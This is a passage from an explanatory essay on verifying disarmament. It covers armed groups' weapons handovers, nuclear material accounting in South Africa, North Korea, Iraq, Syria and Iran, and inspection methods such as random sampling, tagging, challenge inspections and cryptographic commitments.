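A fixed number makes it clear when the handover is finished. Northern Ireland's commissioners had to judge whether the IRA had given up everything, but the monitors in Aceh could count acceptable weapons until they reached the agreed total. This required them to judge each weapon's quality, and they rejected some. Because the group must replace every rejected weapon, disputes about quality are almost inevitable with this design.

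An agreed number is weak because it is partly a bargain. If a group has 1,500 guns and negotiators settle on 1,000, it can keep 500 without breaking that promise. The government may suspect this when it signs, but accept it because it cares more about ending the war. Finding the remaining guns later would then cause much less scandal than a similar find in Northern Ireland, where the IRA had claimed to have given up everything.

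Colombia relied more on records. After the 2016 peace agreement with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), the country's largest rebel group, fighters gathered in agreed zones, where a UN mission registered their individual weapons and locked them in containers. The FARC also disclosed where it had hidden other weapons and explosives, and the mission emptied those stores. This step deals with the heavy weapons that a ratio would miss, but the mission still depended on the FARC to reveal the locations.

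A register also helps explain weapons found later. If soldiers find a rifle whose serial number is on the register, someone must have taken it from storage after the handover; if the number isn't there, the rifle was probably never surrendered. But the FARC's leaders may still have kept their promise, because some fighters rejected the peace agreement and kept their guns. Some IRA members also left for breakaway groups, and without serial numbers Northern Ireland's commissioners had little chance of telling whether the IRA's leaders had held back a weapon or departing members had kept it.

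### Promises and acts in Gaza

US President Donald Trump's September 2025 plan for ending the war in Gaza offered amnesty to members of Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, if they gave up their weapons and committed to peaceful coexistence. It also provided for independent monitors and an internationally funded weapons buyback. The UN does not allow its programmes to pay fighters for weapons, because payments tend to draw more guns into the region and reward people for having fought.

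On 30 July 2026, Trump said that the Board of Peace, the body overseeing the ceasefire, had reached a deal for Hamas's complete disarmament. Ynet's *Trump says Board of Peace reached deal for Hamas’ complete disarmament* (2026) reports that Hamas and other groups would surrender their weapons in phases while Israeli forces withdrew. *Gaza deal explained* (Eichner and Halabi, 2026) adds that tunnels and weapons workshops would also go to a monitored committee. i24NEWS's *Trump announces Board of Peace reached agreement for disarmament of Hamas* (2026) cites a draft under which a Palestinian administration would store the heavy weapons. Storage alone would restrict the weapons rather than complete their surrender, so someone would have to keep checking them.

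| Term on paper | Position at about the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hamas hands over its weapons | No confirmed handover |
| An international force enters Gaza | Israel's cabinet had approved its entry, but it had not deployed |
| A Palestinian committee receives the weapons | Israel had not yet let the committee in |
| Israel withdraws as Hamas disarms | Israel's prime minister insisted on full disarmament first |

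The Israeli prime minister's office said on 10 November that Hamas had "not surrendered a single weapon", according to JNS's *Israel* (2026). Israel is a party to the conflict, but the day before, the Board of Peace had also criticised Hamas for failing to disarm.

The order of the steps explains part of the delay. The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza ‘turning point’* reports that under the board's 15-point plan, Hamas hands over its weapons only after the international force and the committee have entered Gaza. Hamas said in August that it was committed to the plan, but Israel has officially rejected it. The article casts doubt on whether Hamas will disarm even if both the force and the committee arrive, because the foreign troops will not use force and Hamas's leaders still speak of continuing the fight.

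JNS's *Blair* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ruled out Israeli withdrawal until Hamas had fully disarmed, and called for "real disarmament, not fictitious disarmament". Someone would then have to certify that Hamas had no weapons left. Northern Ireland's commissioners could not be certain of this about the IRA, even after years of contact and cooperation. Monitors would have less to certify if each withdrawal were tied to a counted batch of weapons, roughly as in Trump's original plan, but Israel would still need to be confident that Hamas was not handing over its least useful weapons first.

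### The PKK's bonfire

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had fought the Turkish state since 1984, announced in May 2025 that it would disband. That July, a small group of its fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq. The ceremony was evidence only about the weapons burned there, although the PKK had promised to disband the whole organisation.

The burning was not conclusive evidence that even those weapons had been destroyed. The UN standard says that burning is popular because it is visible, but that guns and parts may survive in working order, so staff must destroy them again by another method. A ceremony like this can show other fighters that their leaders are serious. To verify that the whole group has disarmed, a monitor would still need an estimate of the stock, a record of each weapon and access to the remaining stores.

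### What the groups needed before they disarmed

The IRA, the Free Aceh Movement and the FARC all disarmed as part of a political settlement, so it is hard to know how much the monitors contributed. The Independent Monitoring Commission believed that the IRA's leaders had already made a strategic decision to end their campaign. Leaders who have decided to stop fighting will probably give up most of their weapons under any reasonable scheme. Even a well-designed scheme is unlikely to disarm a group that still plans to fight.

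A group that wants to stop fighting still needs to be safe without its weapons. In Northern Ireland, no paramilitary group wanted the public to see it disarming faster than its rivals, which was one reason for keeping the inventories secret. Indonesia reduced its forces in Aceh as the rebels gave up guns. In Gaza, Israel has continued to kill Hamas commanders, and Nickolay Mladenov, the Board of Peace's envoy, has asked Israel to stop so that he can test whether Hamas will disarm.

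Both sides also have to accept the monitor, but the qualities that make a monitor acceptable to the armed group can make him less convincing to everyone else. The IRA trusted de Chastelain partly because he kept its secrets, which also led many unionists to doubt him. Bringing in local witnesses was a sensible compromise. Letting each side choose a witness might have worked even better, if the IRA had agreed.

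Finally, the parties need to know what will happen if someone finds weapons later. Unionists used the February 2006 report as a reason not to share power. The monitoring commission thought the most important issue was how much the IRA's leaders knew. The British government, later answering a question from the Conservative MP Philip Dunne, quoted the monitors' view that if any weapons had been kept, local units had kept them against the leadership's instructions.

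A future agreement could make that distinction in advance. Someone who finds a dead relative's pistol should be able to hand it in without fear of prosecution, or they may keep it. If the monitor finds a large, well-maintained store that the leaders knew about, the group should lose something specific, such as its seats in government or the next stage of a troop withdrawal. The monitor would need the power to investigate who controlled the store, and the parties would have to agree to grant it before anyone found one.

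## Checking a state's declaration against its records

A state that makes nuclear material usually leaves better evidence than an armed group, because its plants have to log what goes in and what comes out. Inspectors can use the logs to work out how much material should exist, then measure how much they can find.

### The material balance

This comparison is a material balance. Inspectors start with what the holder had at the beginning of a period, add what it produced or received, and subtract what it shipped, what it lost and what they can measure now. The remainder is unaccounted for:

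unaccounted for = opening inventory + production and receipts − shipments − losses − measured now

Suppose a plant starts with nothing and produces 1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium, which contains enough of the isotope uranium-235 that it could be used in a bomb. The plant ships 200 kg and loses 10 kg in waste, and inspectors find 750 kg in the store. That leaves 40 kg unaccounted for.

Even an honestly run plant will have some gap, because every scale and sample has an error. Suppose the inspectors' measurement of the 1,000 kg has a standard deviation of 2%, or 20 kg, and the other figures are exact. Measurement error alone would then produce a gap of 40 kg or more about once in 44 times. Inspectors who make false accusations that often will soon lose credibility, so they may wait for a gap of three standard deviations, or 60 kg, before accusing a state of hiding material.

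The IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, roughly one bomb's worth, is 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, 60 kg of uranium contains 54 kg of uranium-235, or more than two significant quantities. The table shows what inspectors gain and lose by choosing a different threshold.

| Gap that triggers an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting one missing significant quantity (about 28 kg at 90%) | Chance of detecting 60 kg missing |
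|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 16% | 65% | 98% |
| 40 kg | 2.3% | 27% | 84% |
| 60 kg | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

At the highest threshold, a state could remove enough material for a bomb and have a 95% chance of passing the check. If inspectors lowered the threshold to 20 kg, they would catch most such removals but would also falsely accuse about one honest plant in six.

The uncertainty in kilograms grows with the size of the programme. With the same 2% error, three standard deviations is 6 kg for a programme that made 100 kg, and 600 kg for one that made ten tonnes. Taking more measurements helps only if their errors are independent. The average of a thousand readings from a scale that reads 1% low will still be 1% low.

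A secret plant fed from a secret mine would not affect the balance at all.

### South Africa's missing bombs

South Africa's declaration was unusually hard to check because the country had destroyed its nuclear weapons before inspectors arrived. Kelley writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that South Africa built seven nuclear explosive devices and had secretly dismantled them by 1991. Kelley was the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff who could investigate the claim. Pabian counts six devices in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995), probably because South Africa never finished the seventh.

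In 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it gave up the right to nuclear weapons, and accepted full IAEA inspection. Other states immediately asked the agency to check that South Africa's inventory was complete. In its first declaration, that October, South Africa listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it had melted into ingots, but did not mention that the uranium came from bombs. Kelley points out that the agreement required a list of material, not an explanation of its purpose.

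The inspectors were suspicious because South Africa had more of this uranium than its research reactor could plausibly need, and much of it was metal. They said nothing publicly and began trying to work out how much the country had produced.

The inspectors first tried to calculate a balance for the whole country but had to give up. As Forden explains, South Africa had used an unusual enrichment process that was still under development and that the IAEA had no experience with. The process left an unexpectedly large amount of uranium stuck in the equipment. The inspectors turned instead to the daily logs of the Y-plant, the pilot plant that had made the highly enriched uranium.

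In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations published by an American government laboratory, former inspectors recall that those logs survived because South African staff had broken their own rules by keeping 15 years of operating records. The inspectors used hand calculators to recalculate the plant's operation over all 15 years. South Africa would not let the records leave the country but allowed the inspectors to take samples. Laboratories in several countries dated the paper and ink, and all reached the same result.

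The inspector who did most of the calculations never doubted that the logs were genuine, because he came to recognise the quirks of the people who had written them. His judgement was subjective but reasonable, since a forger would have had to invent several people's habits and maintain them through years of entries, while also keeping the entries consistent with the physics.

### The drums on the hill

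Reconstructing production also meant checking the waste. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium, which is about 0.7% uranium-235, into a small amount of enriched product and a much larger amount of depleted waste. All the uranium-235 that went in has to be in the product, in the waste or still in the equipment.

A small error in measuring the waste can therefore hide a lot of product. Making 1,000 kg of 90% enriched uranium takes about 218 tonnes of natural uranium and leaves about 217 tonnes of waste, if the waste contains 0.30% uranium-235. If the plant recorded the waste as 0.31%, its records would place about 22 kg of uranium-235, nearly a significant quantity, in the waste when it was really in the product.

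South Africa stored its waste in thousands of drums on a hill. The inspectors wanted a random sample, but Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, told PNNL that it was hard to reach the last drum in the last row. The drums also held a mixture of materials, including old filters. According to Forden, inspectors could not verify the complete balance for at least 13 years, until engineers had developed an industrial-scale machine to measure the drums' contents.

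The IAEA's first results, reported in September 1992, showed "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. Perricos was relieved because he thought the inspectors would otherwise have had to say so themselves.

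After the announcement, the inspectors also had to confirm that the weapons were gone. South Africa had destroyed most of the programme's records but had kept some non-nuclear parts from each bomb, along with papers that listed the parts by number. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could follow the Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault matching the parts to the papers. The inspectors then had the papers driven out to the desert and burned, so that nobody could use them to build the bombs again.

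Burning the records removed a danger, but now nobody can repeat the check. Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is not to destroy evidence before someone has analysed it thoroughly. The inspectors had finished their analysis before the burning, but the IAEA later lost its own files on the day-to-day work, and some that turned up in 2008 were shredded. A sealed archive under joint control would have been a better compromise, though South Africa might not have agreed to one.

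### Why South Africa's cooperation mattered

South Africa promised in writing to give inspectors access to any place at any time, and Kelley reports that it granted every request. It flew them to a disused test site in the Kalahari desert. Kelley's investigation of the weapons took only about 30 person-days in the field, while checking the uranium accounts took hundreds.

Cooperation also helped inspectors interpret physical evidence. At one site where South Africa had tested explosives, they unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium. They traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium and had contaminated one with the other. If South Africa had refused to let them see the workshop or talk to its staff, the uranium would have looked like evidence of secret weapons tests.

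Inspectors agreed not to investigate the programme's foreign suppliers, whom South Africa wanted to protect from prosecution for breaking sanctions, or to ask about the aircraft or missiles that would have carried the bombs. Kelley thinks these limits were reasonable and did no harm. Forden notes more generally that a balance is harder to close when a state will not reveal where its imports came from, because inspectors can't check the supplier's side of the deal.

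A state could hide one thing and still cooperate on everything else. But South Africa let inspectors choose where to go and whom to question, which was a considerable risk if it was hiding anything.

### What "no indication" means

The IAEA reached its conclusions about South Africa in stages. In September 1993 it found that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared, but it was still working on the low-enriched uranium. Kelley gives 1995 as the year it officially finished checking that the first declaration was correct. South Africa did not join the states for which the agency concludes that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use until 2010, and work on the last difficult waste continued until 2012.

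The 2010 statement covered 58 states and, as quoted by the Belfer Center, found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". Such a finding means that inspectors compared a state's declaration with the evidence they could get and found nothing that contradicted it.

Such a finding does not mean that the declaration is complete. It cannot rule out a missing amount smaller than the measurement error, which in the plant described earlier could be a bomb's worth of uranium. It also does not cover questions that inspectors agreed not to ask, or anything the state did not have to declare. South Africa's 1991 list of highly enriched uranium held up under years of checking, even though the declaration left out an entire weapons programme.

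A finding of "no indication" is worth more when inspectors searched widely. The IAEA's policy is to report on the absence of undeclared material in a state only if the additional protocol gives inspectors the extra access they need. Inspectors could make the wording more useful by publishing the smallest gap they would probably have noticed. A government could judge its remaining risk much better from "no indication that more than 60 kg is missing" than from "no indication" alone.

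### Nuclear archaeology

If the records are gone or nobody trusts them, inspectors can look for traces of past production in the plant itself. This method is called nuclear archaeology, and it works best on reactors that use graphite, a form of carbon, to slow neutrons down.

The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also hit the reactor's graphite core, which contains tiny amounts of other elements such as boron and titanium. Each hit can change one isotope of those elements into another. Inspectors drill small samples from different parts of the core, and a laboratory measures how far the isotope ratios have shifted. Inspectors can then calculate how many neutrons passed through each spot and use a computer model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium it made over its lifetime.

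Under good conditions, nuclear archaeology may estimate a reactor's plutonium production to within a few percent. Suppose a reactor made 100 kg of plutonium and the estimate has a standard deviation of 3%. Three standard deviations is 9 kg, slightly more than the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity of plutonium. That is impressively accurate for a small programme. For a programme that made ten times as much, the same percentage would leave 90 kg in doubt. Nuclear archaeology therefore has the same weakness as a balance drawn up from records, in that the uncertainty in kilograms grows with the amount produced.

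The method also measures only the plutonium a reactor produced. It can't show whether the holder extracted that plutonium from the used fuel or where it is now. Inspectors need a largely intact core and a holder who will let them drill into it. In reactors without graphite, they would have to rely on other permanent parts.

Enrichment plants are even harder to check, because they lack the neutrons that would leave a trace. The best physical evidence is usually the waste, but examining it can be slow, as it was with South Africa's waste drums. If a state mixes its waste, loses track of it or re-enriches some of it, calculations based on it become much less certain.

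Inspectors can supplement the physical traces with evidence that wasn't created for inspections. Forden suggests using the size of casting moulds to estimate how much material each weapon contained, and comparing a production plant's output with the amounts that assembly plants received. If the assembly plants received more than the known production plants made, there may be another production plant. He also suggests checking staff records for long unexplained absences, which could mean that experts were working somewhere else. These checks can expose inconsistencies, but they don't give precise quantities.

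### North Korea's plutonium

When North Korea opened its nuclear sites to the IAEA in 1992, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from used reactor fuel once, in 1990. An inspector who only weighed the plutonium would have found the declared amount.

The IAEA also took samples of dust and waste to work out when North Korea had separated plutonium. Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, about 5% of which decays into americium every year. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several dates, which means North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once.

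The samples could not show how much extra plutonium there was. To find out, inspectors asked to sample waste at two undeclared sites, which they had identified from satellite images supplied by a member state. The IAEA's board backed the request in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced in March that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

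### Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons

Weighing North Korea's declared plutonium would have missed a real gap. In Iraq, many people made the opposite mistake and took gaps in the records as evidence of hidden weapons. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the UN's chemical and biological weapons inspectors, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. He said the other 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, were unaccounted for.

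The next month, he warned the council not to jump to the conclusion that the weapons existed. Several governments, including the American and British, were already arguing that Iraq had hidden weapons, and the unexplained quantities became part of their case. After the invasion that March, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with powers no UN inspector had, including the power to jail scientists. It found old chemical shells but no stockpiles.

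Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, without inspectors present and with poor records. South Africa had also destroyed its weapons in secret, but it still had the logs and numbered parts that let inspectors reconstruct much of what had happened. Iraq then made its position worse by falsely denying large parts of its programmes for years. It handed over an important set of documents, kept at a chicken farm, only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By the time Iraq began to cooperate extensively in 2003, few people were inclined to believe it.

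The nuclear inspectors did better. Kelley writes that in 2003 they thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. They acknowledged that nobody can prove a negative, but they had looked for signs of a revived programme and found none, so they were confident, correctly, that there wasn't one.

A discrepancy should worry inspectors less if an honest state would often produce one like it. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30% chance that a state is hiding weapons. If its wartime records are chaotic, it might have a large gap in them 70% of the time if it were honest and 90% of the time if it were cheating. Finding the gap would raise the 30% only to about 36%. A laboratory result that would come from a cheating state 90% of the time, but from an honest one only 5% of the time, would raise it to about 89%. These numbers are invented, but Iraq's missing bombs were closer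 to the first kind of evidence and North Korea's americium to the second.

### Syria's changing declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty. Ships had taken the declared chemicals out of the country by the summer of 2014, and contractors had destroyed them by early 2016.

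The surrender of declared items succeeded despite the civil war. But OPCW staff soon found that the declaration did not match their samples, documents and interviews, and in 2014 the organisation set up a team to resolve the differences. Syria amended its declaration many times. An honest government might need to correct mistakes, but repeated amendments that follow each new piece of evidence suggest a government that admits only what inspectors already know.

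The team eventually raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by the time Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. As in Iraq, an open issue did not show that the weapons still existed. But the evidence against Syria was much stronger, because OPCW investigators had concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017, after the government had supposedly given up its whole stock.

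The new government invited inspectors back, and from March 2025 they could visit suspected sites, collect documents and speak to people who had worked in the programme. The OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, while Assad's government had declared 27 production facilities. Some suspected sites may turn out to be empty or irrelevant, so we can't use these figures to calculate the share that Assad hid. But the number of suspected sites does show how much inspectors still had to learn about the programme more than ten years after the first declaration.

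A change of government removes the people with the strongest reason to lie, but it can also scatter the witnesses and expose the records to looting and fire. Some gaps may remain because nobody still in the country can fill them.

### Iran and the loss of continuity of knowledge

Once inspectors have measured a container, they seal it or point a camera at it, then check for tampering on later visits, so they don't have to reweigh every container on every visit. Chalmers (2015), in *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, calls this continuity of knowledge, meaning that inspectors can show unbroken and unaltered custody of an item. If continuity is lost, the earlier measurement shows only what the container held before the break.

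Israel attacked several nuclear sites in Iran on 13 June 2025. More than a week later, the United States attacked three sites, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day of the first attack. This would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would probably enrich the uranium further before using it in a weapon.

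Inspectors had a good opening figure, since they had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg. They could fill in almost nothing else in the balance, and this was still true in November 2026:

| Part of the balance | What inspectors know about the 60% uranium |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory, 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg, of which they had verified 432.9 kg |
| Production since then | Unknown at all four declared enrichment plants |
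| Shipments | Unknown, though satellite images showed regular traffic at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium |
| Losses | Unknown, since the bombing may have buried or destroyed some of it |
| Measured now | Nothing |

Iran declared one of the four plants, an enrichment plant at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. In February 2021, inspectors lost access to the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and they have been unable to count the centrifuges since. Iran might therefore have centrifuges for a plant it has not declared.

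The agency has had some access. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in June 2026 and returned in September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so those visits provided no information about the uranium enriched to 60%.

Iran and the agency's members disagree about who is responsible. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that the attacks had caused the loss of continuity, and said Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its materials and sites (Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU replied in effect that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran has also said it is committed to resuming full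 inspection once conditions allow, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

Najafi has a point about the cause, and a list of the uranium's locations would help anyone planning another strike. Armed groups refuse to list their weapons for much the same reason. But the gap in the inspectors' knowledge is just as large whoever caused it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier, The Jerusalem Post reported in September 2026. He was saying that inspectors could not reach a conclusion, which is different from finding no indication of missing uranium or finding that Iran had diverted it.

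Even full access would not settle the matter quickly. If inspectors returned and found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. It might be in burst containers under collapsed rock, or someone might have driven it away. Inspectors could search the rubble for uranium but would struggle to measure the amount to within a few kilograms. Accepting the whole gap as losses from the bombing would give Iran an easy way to hide material, but inspectors could repeat the mistake that others made about Iraq if they treated it all as evidence of a hidden bomb.

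Grossi has called for gradual technical steps. A sensible one would be for inspectors to count, weigh and seal the containers Iran can still reach, even before Iran agrees to explain what has happened since June 2025. This would give them a new opening inventory of that material and stop the period they can't account for from getting longer.

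## Sampling, tags, inspections and informants

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container on a holder's list, so they choose some at random. If a share f of the listed items is in violation, perhaps because some drums are empty or hold the wrong material, the chance that a random sample of n items includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the items is false, each random draw has a 1 − f chance of missing them, and all n draws miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. When 1% of the items are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

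The size of the stock hardly affects this result. A sample of 300 works about as well on a million drums as on 10,000, provided that 1% of them are false. But a verifier usually worries about the number of false drums rather than their share. If ten false drums among 100,000 would be enough to do harm, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one, and inspectors would have to open about 26,000 drums to reach 95%. The formula gives 30,000 because it allows for drawing the same drum twice. Inspectors may also open a false drum and fail to recognise it. If they recognise one only half the time, the chance of detection with a sample of 300 and 1% false drums falls from 95% to 78%.

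Sampling is useful where a material balance would be unworkable. In *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) writes that chemistry does not lend itself to the strict accounting used for nuclear material, so inspectors mostly rely on something closer to risk assessment and statistical spot checks. He adds that they do check declared chemical weapons and specialised production equipment systematically. Trapp advised on the treaty's negotiation and then worked for the OPCW for 13 years.

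A store that isn't on the list can never be drawn, even if inspectors open every listed drum.

### Tagging what is allowed

A complete ban on a weapon is easier to check than a limit on its numbers, because finding one banned weapon proves a breach. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, proposed a way to give limits the same advantage. The verifier makes one tag for each weapon the agreement allows, and each permitted weapon gets one. Any weapon without a tag is then illegal, so finding one proves a breach without a full count.

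Without tags, it is hard to combine counts from separate visits. In one example, inspectors see 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. They might have seen 120 different missiles, or as few as 50 if the same missiles were moved between sites.

If a state has 1,000 tagged missiles and 50 untagged ones, inspectors who see 60 at random have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one untagged missile, since these make up 4.8% of the total. Fetter and Garwin work through a harder case, in which a state hides 100 untagged missiles in a large deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of spotting any missile there. Four inspections a year would still have an 80% chance of exposing the violation within two years, however many missiles the agreement allowed.

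Both results assume that the untagged missiles are where someone might see them. If they spend most of their time in storage and are only a tenth as likely as the others to be seen, the 95% in the first example drops to about 26%. If they never leave storage, it drops to zero. Tags make a hidden store more expensive to keep, because the holder can't send untagged missiles to any repair depot or test range that inspectors visit and would need secret depots and ranges. This helps less under a limit than under a ban, since soldiers can train on the legal missiles and leave the hidden ones alone until a war.

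The holder must also be unable to copy a tag or move it to another weapon. A tag on a tank's fender would be nearly useless, because the holder could unbolt the fender and attach it to each tank that inspectors were about to check. Fetter and Garwin suggest tagging the turret, which is much harder to swap. The holder will also worry that the tag is a spying device or a beacon for incoming missiles. To address this, the verifier can supply twice as many tags as needed and let the holder take apart a random half.

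Some holders would refuse to have any device attached to a nuclear warhead. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits the Buddy Tag, an idea from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. The tag is separate from the warhead, and inspectors arrive at short notice to check that tags and warheads match. Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in their slides, *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, that there is "no silver bullet" for showing that no warheads exist outside the scheme.

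Tags are most attractive when the number of weapons is very large. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, considered a European treaty that might limit more than 140,000 weapons in 21 countries, far too many for inspectors to count without great expense and intrusion. But a cheater controls the inspectors' access, and Fetter and Garwin thought it would nearly always delay or refuse a visit rather than let inspectors find an untagged weapon. They also worried that the world might come to accept only an untagged weapon as proof of cheating, when the evidence is likely to be a delayed or refused visit.

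### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to prevent states from keeping inspectors out. Any member state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory, declared or not. Trapp explains that the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states, can block the request only with a three-quarters majority, so an accused state can't stop the inspection with the help of a few allies.

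No state requested a challenge inspection in the first two decades of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but never asked for inspectors. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, an American-led coalition bombed sites it linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one of those sites and argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Inspectors might well have learned more from an intact building than from rubble, though Syria would have had time to empty it first.

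That risk probably explains much of the reluctance. A government might be 60% sure that a site contains weapons, but think the holder has an even chance of clearing it before inspectors get in. It would then have only a 30% chance of being proved right. Otherwise it would have made a public accusation it couldn't support and revealed which site its spies were watching. Asking for an explanation is much less risky, and the treaty lets states do that privately or through the council.

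The power to request a challenge inspection can deter a holder even when unused, if the holder thinks someone might use it. After twenty years without a request, holders had good reason to doubt that anyone would. Member states evidently want to keep the option open, since they have asked OPCW staff more than once to improve their readiness for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025).

Honest holders also have reasons to keep inspectors out, such as trade secrets or military equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty's compromise is managed access, which allows the holder to cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens or let inspectors into only some rooms, chosen at random by the inspectors. In return, the holder must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion. Member states must provide for this in their own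 laws, as the Australian Government (1994) did with a section on managed access.

Inspecting a random selection of rooms gives the holder some privacy, and inspectors can calculate how much it lowers their chance of finding banned work. If they may enter 20 of a building's 100 rooms and the banned work takes up five, they have about a 68% chance of entering at least one of those five. If it takes up a single room, the chance is 20%. Managed access also makes a refusal more informative, because a state that only wants to protect its trade secrets has less need to refuse.

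### Why inspectors randomise

If inspectors visit the same plant every January, the holder will have it in order by then. Because the holder watches the inspectors and adapts, choosing where to look is partly a game between the two. Mathematicians call such problems inspection games.

In a very simple one, the holder can hide a store at either of two sites, and inspectors can visit only one. Keeping the store at site A is worth 4 to the holder because A is close to its factory, while B is worth 2. A store that inspectors find is worth nothing. If inspectors always visit A, the holder uses B and gains 2. If they toss a coin, the holder uses A and gains 2 on average. They do best by visiting A two-thirds of the time:

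- hiding at A is worth 4 × 1/3, or about 1.33
- hiding at B is worth 2 × 2/3, also about 1.33

The holder can't improve on 1.33 even if it knows these odds, so the inspectors can publish their method as long as they keep each day's choice secret. In this game, the holder's best reply is to randomise too, using the less convenient site B two-thirds of the time. Inspectors then find the store on only four visits out of nine, but they also make the holder keep it less often at the site where it is most useful.

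Real holders have more options. They can delay the visit, use a third site unknown to the inspectors, or move the store once inspectors are on their way, which is why short notice matters.

### Sealing a declaration

States and armed groups resist handing over a list of weapons sites partly because it is also a list of targets. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that a state write its whole declaration at the start but reveal it one site at a time. The state would run the declaration through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string, called a commitment. In practice, nobody can recover the file from the string or find two different files that give the same string. When the state later reveals the file, anyone can repeat the calculation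 to check that the file has not changed.

The proposal applies this to North Korea by dividing a map of the country into 151,200 squares, each about a mile across. Every square gets a record stating what is there, or that nothing is. The state adds a secret random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could hash the word "nothing" and see which squares matched. The state then combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until it has one string representing the whole map, which it publishes. To open one square, the state reveals that square's record and 18 hashes, which let inspectors check the record against the published string without learning anything about the rest of the country.

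This gives a secret list one advantage of a published one, because the holder can't rewrite it after seeing what inspectors have found. Northern Ireland's disarmament commission could have published such a string for its secret inventory in 2005, so that anyone who later opened the inventory could check that nobody had altered it.

The commitment can't show that the list was complete. A state can write "nothing" for a square that contains a bomb store, and the hash will still match. If another government suspects that square, it can ask the state to open the record. If the record lists a site, both sides can wait for the scheduled inspection, but if it lists nothing, Philippe and colleagues say a special inspection has to follow. They argue that the risk of exposure gives the state a reason to be honest from the start, but this is true only if someone is likely to suspect the right square.

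The order of the inspections matters too. North Korea is expected to have between 100 and 200 sites to declare. If a tenth of the records were false, inspecting 20 sites at random would have about an 88% chance of exposing at least one. But North Korea might insist on choosing the order, and it would presumably leave the sites with false records until last. The state also has to keep its weapons where they were when it made the commitment, or accurate records will go out of date. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a way to prove that an update to a warhead's record obeys a treaty without revealing the record.

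### Informants and defectors

Inspectors usually need someone to tell them where to look. Satellites can find a large plant, but a warehouse holding a few dozen bombs looks like any other warehouse from above. Often only people who worked there can identify it.

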